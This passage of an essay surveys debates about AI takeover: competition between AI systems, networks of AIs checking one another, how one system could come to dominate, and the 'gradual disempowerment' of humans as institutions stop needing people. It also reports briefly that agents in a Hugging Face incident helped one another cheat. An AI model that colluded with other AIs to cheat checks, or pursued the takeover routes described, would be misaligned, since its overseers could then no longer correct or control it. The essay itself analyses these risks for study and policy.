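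Many optimists rely on competition between different AI systems. Prakash Narayanan, a commentator who once identified with e/acc, expects AI to start improving itself within a year but puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". In Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, he argues that no single system can get far ahead of the rest because AI has many competitors and somebody has to pay for every data centre. He is right that an AI with no income can't keep buying chips, but the customers who pay for a data centre don't necessarily control the AI inside it. Competition between companies makes it less likely that one system will get far ahead, but doesn't make it impossible.

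Craig Kaplan, who has built AI systems since the 1980s, wants to use competition deliberately. He would give millions of people their own superintelligent AIs and link the AIs in networks, where they would check one another's work faster than humans could. He puts the risk of doom at 10 per cent and hopes his plan would reduce it to below 0.01 per cent. In *"Superintelligence.com" Founder's Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, the podcaster Liron Shapira questions whether peaceful AIs could survive beside one that wanted to conquer everything. The plan also works only if the AIs report one another's misconduct, but the agents in the Hugging Face incident often helped one another cheat.

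Growiec and Prettner doubt that a balance between rivals would last. Developers can copy software perfectly onto any available hardware, so a slightly better system can spread, improve itself and eventually dominate. How quickly this happens depends on the size of its advantage. If two AIs start with equal computing power, and one doubles its power every 12 months while the other takes 15, the faster one will have only twice as much after five years and four times as much after ten. Dominance within months would require a much bigger lead, probably in software. Growiec and Prettner also expect people to fare badly if the balance lasts, because competing AIs could still take power and resources from humans.

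### When institutions stop needing people

People could also lose control without any AI trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that steady improvements in AI could end human influence over the economy, culture and the state. People influence these partly by voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people. A company needs staff and a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, so both have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. Once AI can do the same work better and more cheaply, institutions have less reason to meet people's needs.

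In the economy, AI replaces workers and then the managers and investors who decide what to produce. Automated companies might increasingly sell to one another. Growiec and Prettner quote Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's earlier description of this outcome as a "production web" of companies that operate without people and no longer serve human values.

Culture has always depended on people to create ideas and pass them on. Ideas that ruined the people who held them tended to lose supporters, which limited their spread. If AI writes much of what people read and selects what they see, harmful ideas could spread by exploiting human weaknesses, or because AI systems keep repeating them. People who spend much of their time with AI companions may also become less interested in persuading one another.

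The state might become more efficient while listening to its citizens less. On one account, Western countries educated their citizens and gave them the vote partly because they needed productive workers and willing soldiers. Suppose a government raises 70 per cent of its revenue by taxing work, so that a general strike threatens most of its income. If AI companies later pay most of the taxes and the share from work falls to 5 per cent, a strike threatens far less. If machines also do the policing, the government has less reason to fear protests.

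Each loss makes the others more likely. Companies that no longer need many workers can spend more on lobbying for rules that favour AI, and media produced by AI can make those rules seem normal. A government that depends on taxes from AI companies will be reluctant to stop them from automating more jobs. As Kulveit and colleagues emphasise, none of this requires AI systems to coordinate. Each system could obey its owner throughout, even as the owners gradually became unable to understand their businesses or afford to run them differently.

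### Why people might keep control

People might keep their influence after losing their jobs if everyone held shares in AI companies or received a generous income from taxes on them. Norway offers some encouragement. It found oil in 1969, built an enormous public investment fund, and remains a democracy even though much of its wealth doesn't come from taxing people's work. But it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, and the state still needs Norwegians as officials, nurses and soldiers. People also rely on courts and governments to enforce their right to shares and public incomes, and gradual disempowerment would weaken that protection. They could become very rich in absolute terms and still have no way to object if their income later stopped.

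Alternatively, AI might keep obeying, but only a few people would give the orders. Courts and elections might formally continue even though this small elite no longer needed anyone else's cooperation. That would disempower most of humanity, but it wouldn't be an AI takeover as long as the elite stayed in charge.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) doubts that people would stay passive for so long. Jedlička accepts that *Gradual Disempowerment* pays useful attention to society but objects that all the feedback loops it describes make matters worse. Real societies also have feedback that slows a process down, as when unemployed workers organise, voters choose new leaders or governments impose restrictions. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

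Jedlička thinks the expectation of powerful AI could change society before the technology arrives. He compares this to a bank run, where customers who wrongly believe a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs or their country may strike, riot or ban it early. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity". He also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds, and people to divide between those who become attached to AI systems and those who rebel against them. The future might then branch, reverse or change suddenly instead of sliding steadily towards disempowerment.

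The possibility that people will resist is a strong objection to treating gradual disempowerment as the default outcome. Kulveit and colleagues' feedback loops can't explain why companies delayed their own AI work in 2026 or why the US Senate voted to protect state AI laws. But resistance doesn't always succeed, and conflict could lead governments to put AI in charge of policing, or to build military AI faster because they fear a rival. People resist most effectively while employers and governments still need them, and gradual disempowerment reduces that need. If large-scale opposition begins only after most people have lost their jobs, strikes will pose little threat.

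### A slower route to the same end

Successionists could therefore get what they want without an intelligence explosion or a sudden seizure of power. People might hand over more decisions to AI each year, and the businesses and governments it ran would then build the robots it needed to do without people. Human survival would eventually depend on whether AI, or whoever directed it, still wanted people around. Growiec and Prettner point out that extinction could come long after a takeover, either by chance or because an AI had learned something or gained a new ability. Hans Moravec's timescale of a century and Lee's median of 50 years for self-sufficient AI would both leave enough time for all of this.

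Even if a takeover can't happen within months, it could happen later. People would have time to prevent it, but doing so gets harder the longer they wait. If the share of essential work that requires people falls by 20 per cent a year, only about 11 per cent of the original share is left after ten years. Laws that limit what AI may own, command or decide are easier to pass at the start of that decade than at the end. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, to detect a slow loss before it becomes irreversible. Useful measures would include the share of income that comes from work and how often officials overrule an AI's recommendation.

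Christiano, who expects much less time, reaches a similar conclusion. He puts the chance of a takeover at about even if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can (Christiano and Wiblin). He thinks they should probably slow down now and use the time to improve security, governance and risk management, so that they can stop later when stopping matters more. He thinks a delay that left security unchanged would achieve little, because someone could steal a dangerous model from the company that had paused and keep developing it.
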